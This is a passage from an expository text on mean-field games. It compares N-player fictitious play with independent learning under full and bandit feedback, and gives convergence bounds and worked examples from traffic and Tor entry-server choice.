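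Monotonicity and contraction rule out these hard cases, at least in the settings where earlier theorems give efficient algorithms. The hardness results suggest that some such assumption is necessary. Because they are worst-case results, they do not contradict the good performance of fictitious play on many of the random games in *Bench-MFG*.

### Do independent learners follow fictitious play?

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo describe an N-player version of fictitious play in which everybody still responds to the same average distribution of all players' past paths. Each player has a fixed starting point and chooses an optimal path against this average. The N new paths then enter the average with equal weight. If we fix N, let the number of iterations tend to infinity, and then let N grow, the limits approach equilibria of the mean-field game.

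The players follow fictitious play because the procedure prescribes it. To do so, each player must know the costs, observe the distribution of all players' past paths, and solve an optimal control problem. A commuter who knows only their own travel times could not do this.

Players can follow fictitious play without seeing the population if they choose once per round, rewards are linear in the shares, and everyone learns after each round the reward each action would have given. An action's average past reward then equals its reward at the average shares, so choosing the action with the highest average reward so far is fictitious play. In the two-location game, this would produce the same averages as before. The equality would fail if delays grew with the square of the crowd. For example, a road that is full on half of the days and empty on the others has an average squared share of 0.5, but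 the square of its average share is 0.25.

If players learn only the reward of their own action, the same rule can fail completely. Suppose everybody in the two-location game first tries A, then B. With the whole population in one place, they receive −0.6 at A and −1 at B. They have seen B only when it was crowded, so they all choose A forever, even though a single player who moved to B would find it empty and receive 0.

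*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) studies this problem for N players who repeatedly choose among a finite set of actions. Players cannot communicate or observe each other. Each player sees a noisy reward for every action under full feedback, but only for the action they chose under bandit feedback.

Their algorithms use projected gradient steps instead of fictitious play. Each player keeps a mixed strategy and gradually shifts it towards actions with higher rewards. Because players see different random noise, their strategies could drift apart. To prevent this, the algorithms add a penalty of strength τ that pulls every player towards an even mix, but this introduces a bias of order τ. With bandit feedback, players also explore at random, without coordinating, so that they do not all try the same action at once.

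The table gives the guarantees after k rounds. The bounds for independent learning assume monotone rewards and leave out constants. With bandit feedback, they also leave out logarithms.

| Learning rule | What each player observes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| N-player fictitious play | Distribution of all players' past paths | Limits approach equilibria as N grows, with no rate |
| Independent learning, full feedback | Noisy reward of every action | Exploitability at most τ⁻²/√k + τ⁻¹/√N + τ |
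| Independent learning, bandit feedback | Noisy reward of own action | Exploitability at most N^(3/4)/√k + N^(−1/4) |

With full feedback, choosing τ = N^(−1/4) balances the last two terms, and about N^(3/2) rounds reduce the first to the same size. For 10,000 players, this gives an exploitability of order 0.1 after a million rounds. With bandit feedback, the same accuracy takes about N² rounds, or 100 million. A commuter makes only a few hundred trips to work a year, so these guarantees do not explain how real commuters might reach an equilibrium, although learning could typically be much faster than the bounds guarantee. If rewards are strongly monotone, meaning that crowding lowers them by at least a minimum amount, the limiting exploitability improves from order N^(−1/4) to N^(−1/3).

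Yardim and colleagues tested the algorithms on a beach-bar game, city traffic, and access to Tor, an anonymity network whose two to three million users each choose an entry server. Tor is a natural application because a server's delay depends mainly on its current load and nobody coordinates the users.

All of these results concern games without states, in which players face the same choice every round. When actions also affect a player's later state, each player has to learn the value of future states while the others change their behaviour. Yardim and colleagues know of no guarantee for independent learning by finitely many players in dynamic monotone games. For stationary games, existing guarantees either use a weaker, subjective notion of equilibrium or require strong regularisation and many samples.
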